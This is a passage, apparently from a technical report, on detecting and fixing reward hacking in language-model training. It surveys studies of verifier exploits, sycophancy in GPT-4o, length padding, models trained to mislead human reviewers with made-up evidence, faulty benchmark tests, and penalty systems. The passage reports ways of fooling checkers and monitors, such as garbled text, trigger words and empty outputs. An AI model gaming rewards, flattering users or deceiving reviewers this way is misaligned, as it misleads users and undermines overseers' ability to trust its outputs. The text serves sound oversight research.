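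Reading the agent's reasoning doesn't always help either. Thaman found an explicit justification for the exploit in the reasoning of 72% of exploit runs. In the other 28%, a monitor would have to recognise the exploit from the agent's actions.

### False passes in mathematics

Rule-based mathematics verifiers rarely accept a wrong answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular ones on answers from a strong open model, and more than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct. The verifiers' main fault is rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form.

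Gupta and Joshi describe one exception, a checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A test on typical problems could easily miss this because few of them have such large answers. Another exception is a correct final answer reached by wrong reasoning. If developers want sound reasoning, this is also a false pass, and a reviewer can find it only by reading the working.

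Language models used as checkers accept more answer formats, but also more wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares the two kinds of checker on 500 competition problems.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0 | 52 |
| Language model | 168 | 81 |

At most 251 of the answers the language model accepted were correct, so at least 40% of its passes were false. At that rate, reviewers can find errors without a ranking. One problem asked for the value of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. The response changed some of the signs and left the answer box empty, but the language model still accepted it.

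A more accurate checker isn't necessarily harder to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a small language model to check answers. On a fixed set of difficult cases, 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68% before training, and it accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%. But when they used it in reinforcement learning, the training reward eventually rose above the reward calculated by GPT-4o, which they treated as the truth. The model they were training had found patterns that fooled the checker. They saw no evidence of reward hacking with the original, less accurate checker. The best checkpoint from that run averaged 57.3 across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for the run with the trained checker.

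In separate tests, the researchers could use empty characters or garbled text to fool checkers that write out their reasoning. A checker that gives only a verdict was harder to fool, and a training run that used it showed no reward hacking.

Similar failures in other studies would have been easy to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, and most of those five were producing mainly empty outputs within about 170 steps. A reviewer who read the accepted answers from shortest to longest would probably have found these exploits while they were still rare.

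How consistently a checker makes an error can matter more than how often the error occurs at first. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a run with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. A reviewer who finds a false pass can therefore submit other wrong answers with the same feature to see whether they also pass.

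An audit done before training can also become outdated as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model checker that had no reference answer and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. The strong model's mistakes were presumably more convincing, and they might convince a human reader too.

Simple exploits may be detectable without special tools. In a small experiment, a researcher trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to evaluate arithmetic expressions. The researcher planted a bug in the checker so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this exploit on its own. The researcher then put that wrong answer in the prompt as the result of a previous attempt, added an example of copying it, and made the expressions longer. Within about five training steps, the model was copying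 the wrong answer every time, and its true accuracy had fallen from 64% to zero.

The researcher also trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to distinguish copied answers from honest ones. Its AUROC was 0.998, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every copy. That comparison requires knowing about the loophole, but a reader who didn't know about it would still notice that the model had given a number with no working. The probe gave no useful early warning, since its AUROC was only 0.565 before the model began to write.

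When the checker also required several lines of working, the model solved the problems honestly rather than learning to disguise the copying, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This result comes from one very small model and a single run of each set-up, so larger models may behave differently. The models that Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained did write plausible working for answers they had copied.

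## Evidence of reward hacking outside the highest scores

Top-score review finds an exploit only if outputs that use it rank near the top and the reader recognises it. Failed attempts at cheating usually rank too low, some exploits are too rare to appear in the pool of outputs, and a stock opening such as "Okay" looks normal in any one reply. Top-score review also misses other kinds of reward hacking that are common and successful, including one that reached ChatGPT users.

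### Habits spread over every score level

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later.

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a longer account in May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI thinks this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

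Sorting by score might reveal little when the scorer slightly favours one kind of reply. Suppose half of a model's replies are agreeable and half are frank, and both kinds are equally good. Scores for each kind are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the scorer adds 0.2 to every agreeable reply. An agreeable reply then outscores a frank one 56% of the time, so training favours agreeableness a little at every step. The top 1% of replies is 63% agreeable, compared with 50% of a random sample. A reviewer who read 100 replies from each group could easily miss that difference, even if they counted the agreeable ones, and no single reply would look like an exploit.

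OpenAI has not published scores for individual replies, so nobody outside the company can check how the sycophantic ones ranked. According to OpenAI, internal experts spend a lot of time talking with each new model before its release. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

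The model did well on the automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released it despite a vague unease among its experts. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

The users' approval was weak evidence because the reward came partly from the same kind of approval. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on thumbs-up ratings will do well in a trial that counts them. The experts' impressions were less precise, but they did not depend on the ratings, and they came from ordinary conversations with the model rather than from its highest-scoring replies.

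OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" to a particular reward. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies, mostly in metaphors. A single mention in an answer is harmless, and OpenAI was not concerned at first. When the word became still more common with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style of conversation, produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy replies therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies.

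To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores on average to the outputs with those words. As mentions of goblins increased in replies with the Nerdy instructions, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the instructions, where the reward did not apply. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it had the same habit.

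Developers can make the same comparison for any feature that a program can detect. They average the advantage of the outputs that have the feature and subtract the average for those that don't. In the example of agreeable and frank replies, about 400 replies of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the bonus of 0.2. The training run has already computed the scores, so nobody has to read those replies. A word count is enough to detect goblins, while detecting sycophancy would require a language model to label the replies.

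This comparison requires someone to think of the feature first, as a safety researcher at OpenAI did after noticing a few mentions of goblins. The difference in scores also doesn't show that the scorer is wrong, because agreeable replies might really be more helpful, so experts still have to judge whether the feature deserves its extra reward.

### Exploits with middling scores

An output can score badly and still be the best response to its prompt. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, describe an exploit that probably spread this way. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics and wanted it to reason for longer about problems it couldn't yet solve. Their reward therefore depended on the length $L$ of the response as well as on whether the answer was right:

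$$R_{\text{wrong}}(L) = -5\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right), \qquad R_{\text{correct}}(L) = 1.5 + 0.5\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the length limit, which was 14,336 tokens. A response that reached the limit scored −10.

| Share of the length limit used | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9.8 | 2.0 |
| 25% | −8.5 | 1.9 |
| 50% | −5.0 | 1.5 |
| 75% | −1.5 | 1.1 |
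| 90% | −0.2 | 1.0 |

In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, the reward was meant to encourage more thinking. With enough training, the model began to earn it on hard questions by repeating itself to lengthen its reasoning. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which they take as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

A list of the highest rewards in the batch would not contain these padded responses. Every correct answer scores at least 1 and no wrong answer scores above 0, so a reviewer working down from the top would have to read all the correct answers first. In a batch of 512 responses with 40% correct, that would be 205 responses.

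Training can still reinforce the padding strongly. Suppose the model writes 16 wrong responses to a hard prompt. Fifteen use a quarter of the length limit, and one uses three quarters by repeating itself. The padded response has an advantage of 6.6. On an easy prompt where 15 of 16 responses are correct and all use a quarter of the limit, each correct response has an advantage of only 0.65. Yeo and colleagues used a training method that compares the reward with a learned prediction instead of the group's average, so their figures would differ, but a padded response would also earn more reward than predicted on a prompt the model usually fails.

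They report only signs of reward hacking and give no scores for the padded responses. The claim that these responses ranked low in the batch is inferred from the reward formula. There is little doubt about it, though, because under that formula a wrong answer can't score above a correct one, however much it is padded.

Sorting by advantage would put such responses near the top of the list, but it would mix them with real successes, since a single correct answer among 15 short wrong ones has an advantage of 9.7. A more direct method is to read the highest-scoring response to each prompt on which every response failed. If these responses are all long and repetitive, the reviewer has found the exploit. This also works for other scorers that give partial credit, such as a rubric that awards points for mentioning a symptom even if the diagnosis is wrong.

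Once reviewers know the pattern, a program can look for it. Yeo and colleagues penalised every token in a repeated sequence of 40 tokens, and the model trained with this penalty did better on benchmarks and wrote shorter reasoning. They noticed that the model padded more when its accuracy was low, because length then increased its reward more. The hardest prompts are therefore a good place to look first.

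### Outputs that persuade the reviewer

Reading the outputs that contain reward hacking doesn't help if the reviewer accepts them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple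 tests.

They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the readers and programmers accepted a wrong output on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

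| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The readers said they approved of the trained model's arguments for being consistent and citing evidence, but the model had made up some of that evidence. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer tried, but after training, some passed all three to five of the reviewer's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the reviewer's first test.

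The effect on a review could be large. Suppose 30 of the 100 outputs on a reviewer's list are wrong. At the rates for the general reward model, the reviewer would notice 16 of them before training and only nine afterwards. The model would seem to have improved, although it made just as many errors. Wen and colleagues warn that spot-checking a few examples can mislead developers in this way. They chose questions at random, so they did not test high-scoring outputs separately. However, an output that scores well because it sounds convincing is likely to convince people too.

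A later re-examination casts doubt on how the models came to be so misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the experiment's code, intending to build on it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. The original starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

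They found two problems that could explain this. The code cut each story to fit a prompt limit of 482 tokens, and the reward model did not see the story at all. In their check, GPT-4o judged about 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened stories. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so the reward model had little to reward except plausible arguments. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

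Chandna and colleagues then fixed these problems for the reading task and repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept Llama 3.1 but left out part of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but other changes must also have contributed to the difference between the experiments.

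The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, because people who judge a model's answers often can't read a long source either. But their paper did not mention these limits and presented the set-up as ordinary. A developer who found that a reward model for reading questions had never seen the texts would normally fix that.

Chandna and colleagues' results undermine the claim that standard training on human feedback makes models more misleading, at least for the reading task with the general reward model. They did not repeat the study with human reviewers, retrain the programming model or test the other reward model, although it was also never given the stories. The programming result is probably less affected, since about two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete. The reward for the programming task was deliberately weak, but weak tests are common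 in real training.

The measurements of the reviewers are still valid. People with relevant experience accepted many wrong outputs, and they accepted more after the model trained against a scorer that could not distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. The cause of the scorer's weakness matters less to someone reviewing a training run, because a review is supposed to find accidental faults like these. Chandna and colleagues found this one by noticing how often the model chose the same letter. A reader who judged each argument separately could have missed it.

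### Giving reviewers more time, better information or a different list

The three-minute limit explains some of the reviewers' mistakes. At 250 words a minute, reading a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes. The correct answers in the dataset came from three to five people who worked without a time limit, so careful readers could find them.

Reviewers can therefore learn more by reading fewer outputs more thoroughly. In a little over eight hours, a reviewer can read 100 outputs for five minutes each or 25 for 20 minutes each. Suppose 30% of the outputs are wrong, and the quick reader notices 30% of the errors while the careful reader notices all of them. The careful reader finds almost as many errors as the quick reader, seven or eight compared with nine, and correctly estimates that about 30% of the outputs are wrong, whereas the quick reader would estimate 9%.

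A team can also measure how many errors its reviewers miss by adding outputs with known errors to the list, then correct the count. If a reviewer misses 70% of the known errors and finds nine new ones, the outputs they reviewed probably contain about 30 new ones. The added outputs should come from the latest checkpoint, since errors from an untrained model may be easier to spot.

Another remedy is to choose outputs for expert review by something other than the score. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses a lie detector, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. They trained it on responses that people had labelled as truthful or deceptive. When preparing the preference data for a reward model, they sent the responses that the detector flagged to an expensive, reliable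 evaluator and the rest to a cheap one.

In one simulation, the cheap evaluator preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of responses from a model with 1 billion parameters were deceptive and undetected after training, compared with 14% from a model with 405 billion. The method works less well when the detector's training data differ from the responses it checks, because the detector then flags so many truthful responses that the method may no longer save the expensive evaluator much work.

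The results for unplanned errors are less encouraging. Wen and colleagues tried a similar classifier on their own models, and it did little better than chance, although it was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A lie detector relies on an internal difference between true and false statements, and a model that is mistaken may not have one. Training against a monitor can also make reward hacking harder to detect, so Hollinsworth and colleagues use the detector only to label preferences, not as a penalty during reinforcement learning.

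### Correct outputs that score too low

A scorer can also misdirect training by rejecting good work. This isn't reward hacking in itself, but it gives exploits a larger scoring advantage over legitimate work. A reviewer who reads only the highest-scoring outputs won't see the good work that was rejected.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how common such errors can be. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and hidden tests check each repair. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

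| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details of the solution that the task doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| The tests check for functions that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three bugs. Its description covers only one, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

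The 59.4% figure applies to the tasks that were hardest for o3, which are more likely than the rest to have faulty tests. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Faults remained even though three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024.

SWE-bench Verified tests finished models, but developers build training tasks in much the same way. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task whose tests require a specific name that the task description doesn't give. Ten attempts are correct but use other names, five are wrong, and one passes because the model found the name in a leftover file. The passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.94, while the ten correct attempts and the five wrong ones all get −0.06. The update therefore makes copying the name more likely and honest repairs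 less likely.

In a related case from the audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them depend on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning included the idea that the parameter might have been added around a certain version of the software, which suggests that the model remembered the project's history from its training data. A reviewer who read only the passing attempt might see a knowledgeable and correct repair, and would recognize the test as unfair only after also reading the failed attempts.

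To find such faults, reviewers have to start with the lowest-reward outputs. OpenAI selected tasks with low success rates, and more than half of them were faulty. Reviewers of a training run can do the same with prompts that the model rarely or never solves. A program can help by grouping the failures by error message. If most attempts at a task fail because the same function name is missing, the test is probably faulty. The review still takes a lot of work, because six reviews for each of 138 tasks come to at least 828 reviews.

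Rule-based verifiers in mathematics also reject correct answers, but those mistakes are easier to check, because a reader only has to compare the rejected answer with the reference.

### Estimating how common reward hacking is

Reading only the highest-scoring outputs cannot show how common reward hacking is, because outputs selected by score may not represent the rest. Suppose a reviewer reads the top 100 of 10,000 outputs and finds 30 that use an exploit. The total could be 30, if the other 9,900 outputs contain none, or about 3,000, if exploits are equally common at every score, and the reviewer cannot tell from the top 100 which figure is closer.

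The remedy is to add a random sample from the rest. The reviewer reads the top 100 and another 100 chosen at random from the remaining 9,900. Each output in the random sample then stands for 99 outputs. If the reviewer finds 30 exploits in the first group and one in the second, the estimated total is

$$\hat H = 30 + \frac{9{,}900}{100}\times 1 = 30 + 99 = 129$$

or about 1.3% of all outputs. The first term is an exact count, provided the reviewer made no mistakes. The second depends on a single discovery and is very uncertain. Its standard error is about 99, as large as the term itself. The table gives the estimate and a 95% confidence interval for the total, depending on how many exploits the random sample contains.

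| Exploits in the random 100 | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 to 390 |
| 1 | 129 | 33 to 570 |
| 2 | 228 | 54 to 730 |
| 3 | 327 | 92 to 870 |

If the remaining outputs contain 99 exploits, a random sample of 100 will include none of them about 37% of the time. A reviewer who then reported a total of 30 would understate the true total of 129 by a factor of about four. The report should therefore include the interval for the total, which would still contain 129 in that case.

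Reading 200 outputs at random would give a slightly more precise estimate of the exploit rate than the combined sample does. With 129 exploits among 10,000 outputs, the standard error of the estimated total would be about 80 instead of 99. But the reviewer would have only two or three exploits to learn from, compared with 31 in the combined sample.

Reading more random outputs narrows the interval slowly. To cut the standard error of the second term to a quarter of its current value, the reviewer would have to read about 1,400 of the 9,900 outputs, which takes around 117 hours at five minutes each. Teams that review every checkpoint can pool their random samples, but the result is then an average over a period in which the exploit may have spread.

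Reviewers can also use the random sample to find outputs that are missing from the top of the list, such as padded wrong answers, failed attempts to cheat and correct work that the scorer rejected. They should count these separately because each affects training differently.

Both parts of the estimate assume that the reviewers make no errors. Each honest output in the random sample that they mistake for an exploit adds 99 to the total. If they accept exploits as often as the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted the trained model's wrong programs, they miss 48% of the exploits they read, and an estimate of 129 should be about 250.

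## Experiments that use what reviewers find to repair the reward

Developers have to change the reward, not just count exploits, to stop training from reinforcing them. Researchers have tried collecting new judgements on high-scoring outputs and retraining the reward model, refining the scoring criteria, penalising or discarding outputs that contain the exploit, and correcting the faulty test. But nobody seems to have published a trial in which experts read the highest-scoring outputs, used what they found to repair the reward, and compared the result with a run that had no such review. In the existing trials, crowdworkers or language models did the reading.

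### New comparisons from later models

Bai and colleagues thought their preference models were unreliable at high scores because the training data contained few excellent replies. To get more of them, they repeated a cycle:

1. They trained the best language model they could against the current preference models.
2. Crowdworkers talked with that model and chose between pairs of its replies, which tended to score higher than the replies in the earlier data.
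3. The researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new preference models on the combined data.
4. They trained new language models against these preference models and started again.

More data usually helps, whatever its source, so they also compared two datasets of equal size. One had about 44,000 comparisons from early models. The other had about 15,000 each from early models, models that used a preference model to pick the best of several candidate replies, and models trained in the cycle. With all other settings the same, crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model trained with the mixed data. The experiment covered only helpfulness, so it doesn't show whether the cycle would also have stopped the habit of recommending therapy.

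The new comparisons were harder to learn from. The final preference model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from early models, 70% from the models that picked their best reply, and 67% from the cycle. So it still disagreed with them on a third of the pairs whose replies were most like those the next round of training would produce.

When both replies share an exploit, such as recommending therapy, the crowdworker's choice between them also can't show that it is a problem. Bai and colleagues were concerned that training makes replies less varied, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the model at once. A reviewer who has already found an exploit can pair replies that contain it with replies that don't.

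### What changes over several rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of a similar cycle with simulated labellers. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between responses to 1,000 instructions. The language model had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

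The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. By the fourth round, this meant four times as much data as using the latest round alone, which probably explains part of the advantage. But reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did much better than the first-round reward models, which had the same amount of data. As Bai and colleagues also found, comparisons were more useful when they came from a model that had already trained against the scorer.

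Keeping the old reward models was less useful than keeping the old data. With the smallest reward models, neither averaging their scores nor merging their weights was clearly better than using only the latest model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data.

The most important result for a reviewer is that restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable way to resume training after a repair. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest model led to steady improvement on average but didn't rescue the worst runs.

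Correcting the scorer may therefore not be enough once an exploit dominates the model's outputs, and developers may also have to return to an earlier checkpoint. The earlier they find the exploit, the less training they lose. However, these models were very small, and the simulated labels don't cover exploits that fool people.

### Criteria drawn from the best responses

A rubric has a different weakness at high scores, because two very good responses often meet the same criteria and tie. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, a language model judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

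$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i V_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $V_i$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.

GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing two responses and adding or changing criteria to separate them. In the repeated version, a pool of candidate responses was scored with the current rubric, GPT-4.1 compared the two with the highest scores and improved the rubric, and the pool was scored again. This is close to top-score review with a language model as the reviewer. For one medical prompt, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, because only one answer mentioned the imaging.

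The candidate responses came from other, stronger models. The "good" ones came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "diverse" pool had 16 responses per prompt from a wider set of strong models. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each kind of rubric. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of Qwen3-8B-Base.

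| Source of the criteria | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair of great responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of great responses | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs of great and diverse responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |
| No rubric, imitation of great responses | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |

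On the general prompts, the difference between one good pair and one great pair is 3.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test prompts, that gap could be due to chance, and so could the final gain from diversity. But the rubrics ranked in the same order in all three columns and on a fourth set of prompts, so the overall trend is convincing. In the last row, imitating the great responses worked nearly as well as using the rubric from one great pair, except in finance.

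GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. Zhang and colleagues chose this to avoid confusing rubric errors with disagreements between judges, but it may exaggerate the gains. Scores on a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria also rose, from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the best one.

The refinements improved scoring near the top, which fits the argument that errors there do the most harm. On pairs of responses from the stronger Qwen model, the rubric's agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% to 49.2% with four great pairs. (The researchers counted ties as wrong, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean worse than guessing.) On weaker responses, the increase was smaller, from 66.2% to 68.9%. But accuracy near the top can't fully explain the win rates, because the diverse pairs led to the highest ones despite slightly lower accuracy there (47.9%).

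In longer runs on health and finance, models trained with the first rubric or with a single refinement peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained with several diverse refinements also declined, but much later.

These refinements mainly help a scorer tell excellent responses from very good ones, not catch bad responses with top scores. Responses from other models won't contain exploits the model in training discovered. A team could make the same comparisons with the highest-scoring rollouts from its own run, but it would need a reader who can tell when the difference between two rollouts is an exploit.

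### Penalties written while the model trains

Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize, a system that looks for exploits during the training run, in counselling and fiction. The reward model continues to score every response, and two other language models write and apply penalties.

1. Every five training steps, the system takes 32 of the 512 rollouts from the previous step, choosing two at random from each of 16 prompts.
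2. It gives them to GLM 5.2, a large language model, with their scores, the current penalties and a label that says whether each rollout scored above or below its group's average.
3. GLM 5.2 looks for flaws that appear in the higher-scoring responses but not in the lower-scoring ones. It describes each flaw so that a judge can recognise it in a single response, and cites examples. Its instructions tell it to return an empty list rather than penalise good work.
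4. The system drops any proposal without examples from at least two prompts, and any that an existing penalty already covers. It adds at most one new penalty each time.
5. A smaller language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new rollout against all the active penalties.
6. The system removes a penalty when no checked rollout in a step triggers it. If the flaw returns, a later reading can bring the penalty back.

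The reward for a response is then

$$r = s - \lambda n$$

where $s$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of active penalties that the response triggers. Baldo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, losing half a point reduces a response's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to 38%.

A penalty works only while some responses still avoid the flaw. If all 16 responses to a prompt trigger the penalty, the deduction cancels out when their advantages are computed.

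The counselling run produced 20 penalties, including penalties for asking several questions at once, opening with filler such as "Okay, so", and telling clients they had reached an insight before they had said so themselves. The 15 in creative writing included penalties for stories that raise the stakes to a cosmic scale and for villains who change sides after one short speech. Rare behaviours disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, while the most common ones continued at a low rate.

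| Benchmark score | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, Dynalize | Fiction, reward model only | Fiction, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average over steps 150 to 200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

As the first row shows, the late average with Dynalize was higher than the best checkpoint without it, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would not have worked as well. Benchmark scores with Dynalize still fell after their peak, but much less. In counselling, the reward model's own score late in training was only slightly lower with penalties, at 0.92 compared with 1.00 without them.

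GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients in the counselling benchmark and graded the conversations, so its grades could have favoured a model trained on its own penalties. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models grade the same conversations. Late in training, Dynalize was ahead by 0.45 points when GLM 5.2 graded, and by 0.46 and 0.64 when the other two did. No humans graded the conversations. About half of the gain came from one of the benchmark's five parts, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid formulas. The penalties directly target unnatural and formulaic replies. The score for clinical accuracy also rose, but only from 3.54 to 3.73.

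### Random samples with scores as labels

Dynalize chooses rollouts at random, rather than only from the top of the ranking, and uses their scores to show the reader which ones training reinforces. The reader can compare rewarded responses with unrewarded ones, and may notice an exploit that beats the group's average but never ranks first.

The disadvantage of a random sample is that it rarely contains a rare exploit. Suppose an exploit always outscores the other responses to its prompt and is equally likely on every prompt. The table gives the chance that one reading contains examples of the exploit from at least two of the 16 prompts, as Dynalize requires.

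| Share of responses with the exploit | Two random responses per prompt | Two highest-scoring responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 71% |
| 5% | 47% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 84% | Over 99% |

The system has another chance to catch the exploit every five steps, but the exploit may spread in the meantime. In the counselling run, responses that opened with "Okay" became more common, just as they did without Dynalize, until a penalty covered them. Baldo and colleagues did not try a version that reads the highest-scoring responses. One compromise would be to read the top response and a random lower-scoring one for each prompt. This would keep the comparison between higher- and lower-scoring responses and still find most of the rare exploits of this kind.

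No expert reads the outputs or approves the penalties, and an expert might disagree with some of them. One penalises counsellors who, before making an observation, invite the client to correct it, which could be good practice. Another penalises stories that serve as an allegory for an emotional lesson, which is a matter of taste. Other penalties are too strict because the judge sees only one response at a time. A single "Okay" at the start of a reply does no harm, but the judge has to penalise every reply with that kind of opening.

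Experts could review the penalties instead of the outputs. If it took ten minutes to review each penalty with a few examples, the 20 counselling penalties would take a little over three hours, less than half the time needed to read 100 outputs.

### Retraining the reward model on known exploits

Baldo and colleagues also used the penalties to build training data for repairing the reward model. In each new pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter, while the other response, to the same prompt, triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 samples, retrained the reward model and used it in a new run.

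The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The reward model's accuracy on the standard test was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% afterwards, so the test did not predict the fall in the benchmark score.

The exploits found in the new run overlap with the original ones more than Baldo and colleagues suggest when they call them mostly different. Both lists include asking several questions at once, repeating the client's words before asking a question, and explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion, so retraining seems not to have completely removed those preferences. Many of the original penalties were for excessive length, but one new entry penalises replies as short as "Night." The new reward model may therefore have overcorrected.

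This result doesn't show that new expert judgements would also fail. Nobody relabelled the responses, and the preferred ones had to score well with the old reward model, so the new pairs reproduced much of its scoring. The experiment also included only one round of retraining. But Wolf and colleagues found some overoptimization even after four rounds with new labels, so retraining is unlikely to be a permanent solution.

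Giving the reward model more context didn't stop the hacking either. In another experiment, the model replied up to four times to a simulated patient, so the reward model could detect when a reply repeated an earlier habit. The benchmark score still rose and then fell without penalties, but stayed high with them.

### Penalising or discarding flagged programs

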